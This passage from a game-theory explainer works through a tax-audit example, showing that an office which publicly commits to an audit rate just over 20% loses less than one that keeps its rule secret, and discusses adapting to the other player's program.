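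4. Does your program adapt to what the other player submits? If so, ask what that player would submit if they knew how yours adapts.
5. Does the reader gain enough to cover the cost of reading, and will they read your rule before they commit?

A tax office can audit a taxpayer at a cost of 1. A taxpayer who cheats gains 2 if not audited and loses 8 if audited. The office loses 6 if it misses the cheating. If the office keeps its audit rule secret, then in equilibrium it audits 20% of the time, the taxpayer cheats 1/6 of the time, and the office loses 1 on average.

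If the office instead commits publicly to auditing just over 20% of the time, the taxpayer does best to be honest, and the office loses only about 0.2. The office should therefore reveal the rule but not whom it will audit. If it revealed that too, the taxpayer would cheat whenever no audit was coming, and the office could prevent this only by auditing every time, in which case it would again lose 1.

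If the office could read the taxpayer's plan and audit only when the plan was to cheat, the taxpayer would be honest and the office would lose nothing. Adapting to the other player's program is a weakness in Chicken, but it helps the office here because the taxpayer's best response is to do what the office wants.

At an audit rate just over 20%, an honest taxpayer gets a payoff of 0, the same as the average under the secret rule. Since the taxpayer gains nothing from reading the rule, the office should make it free to read.
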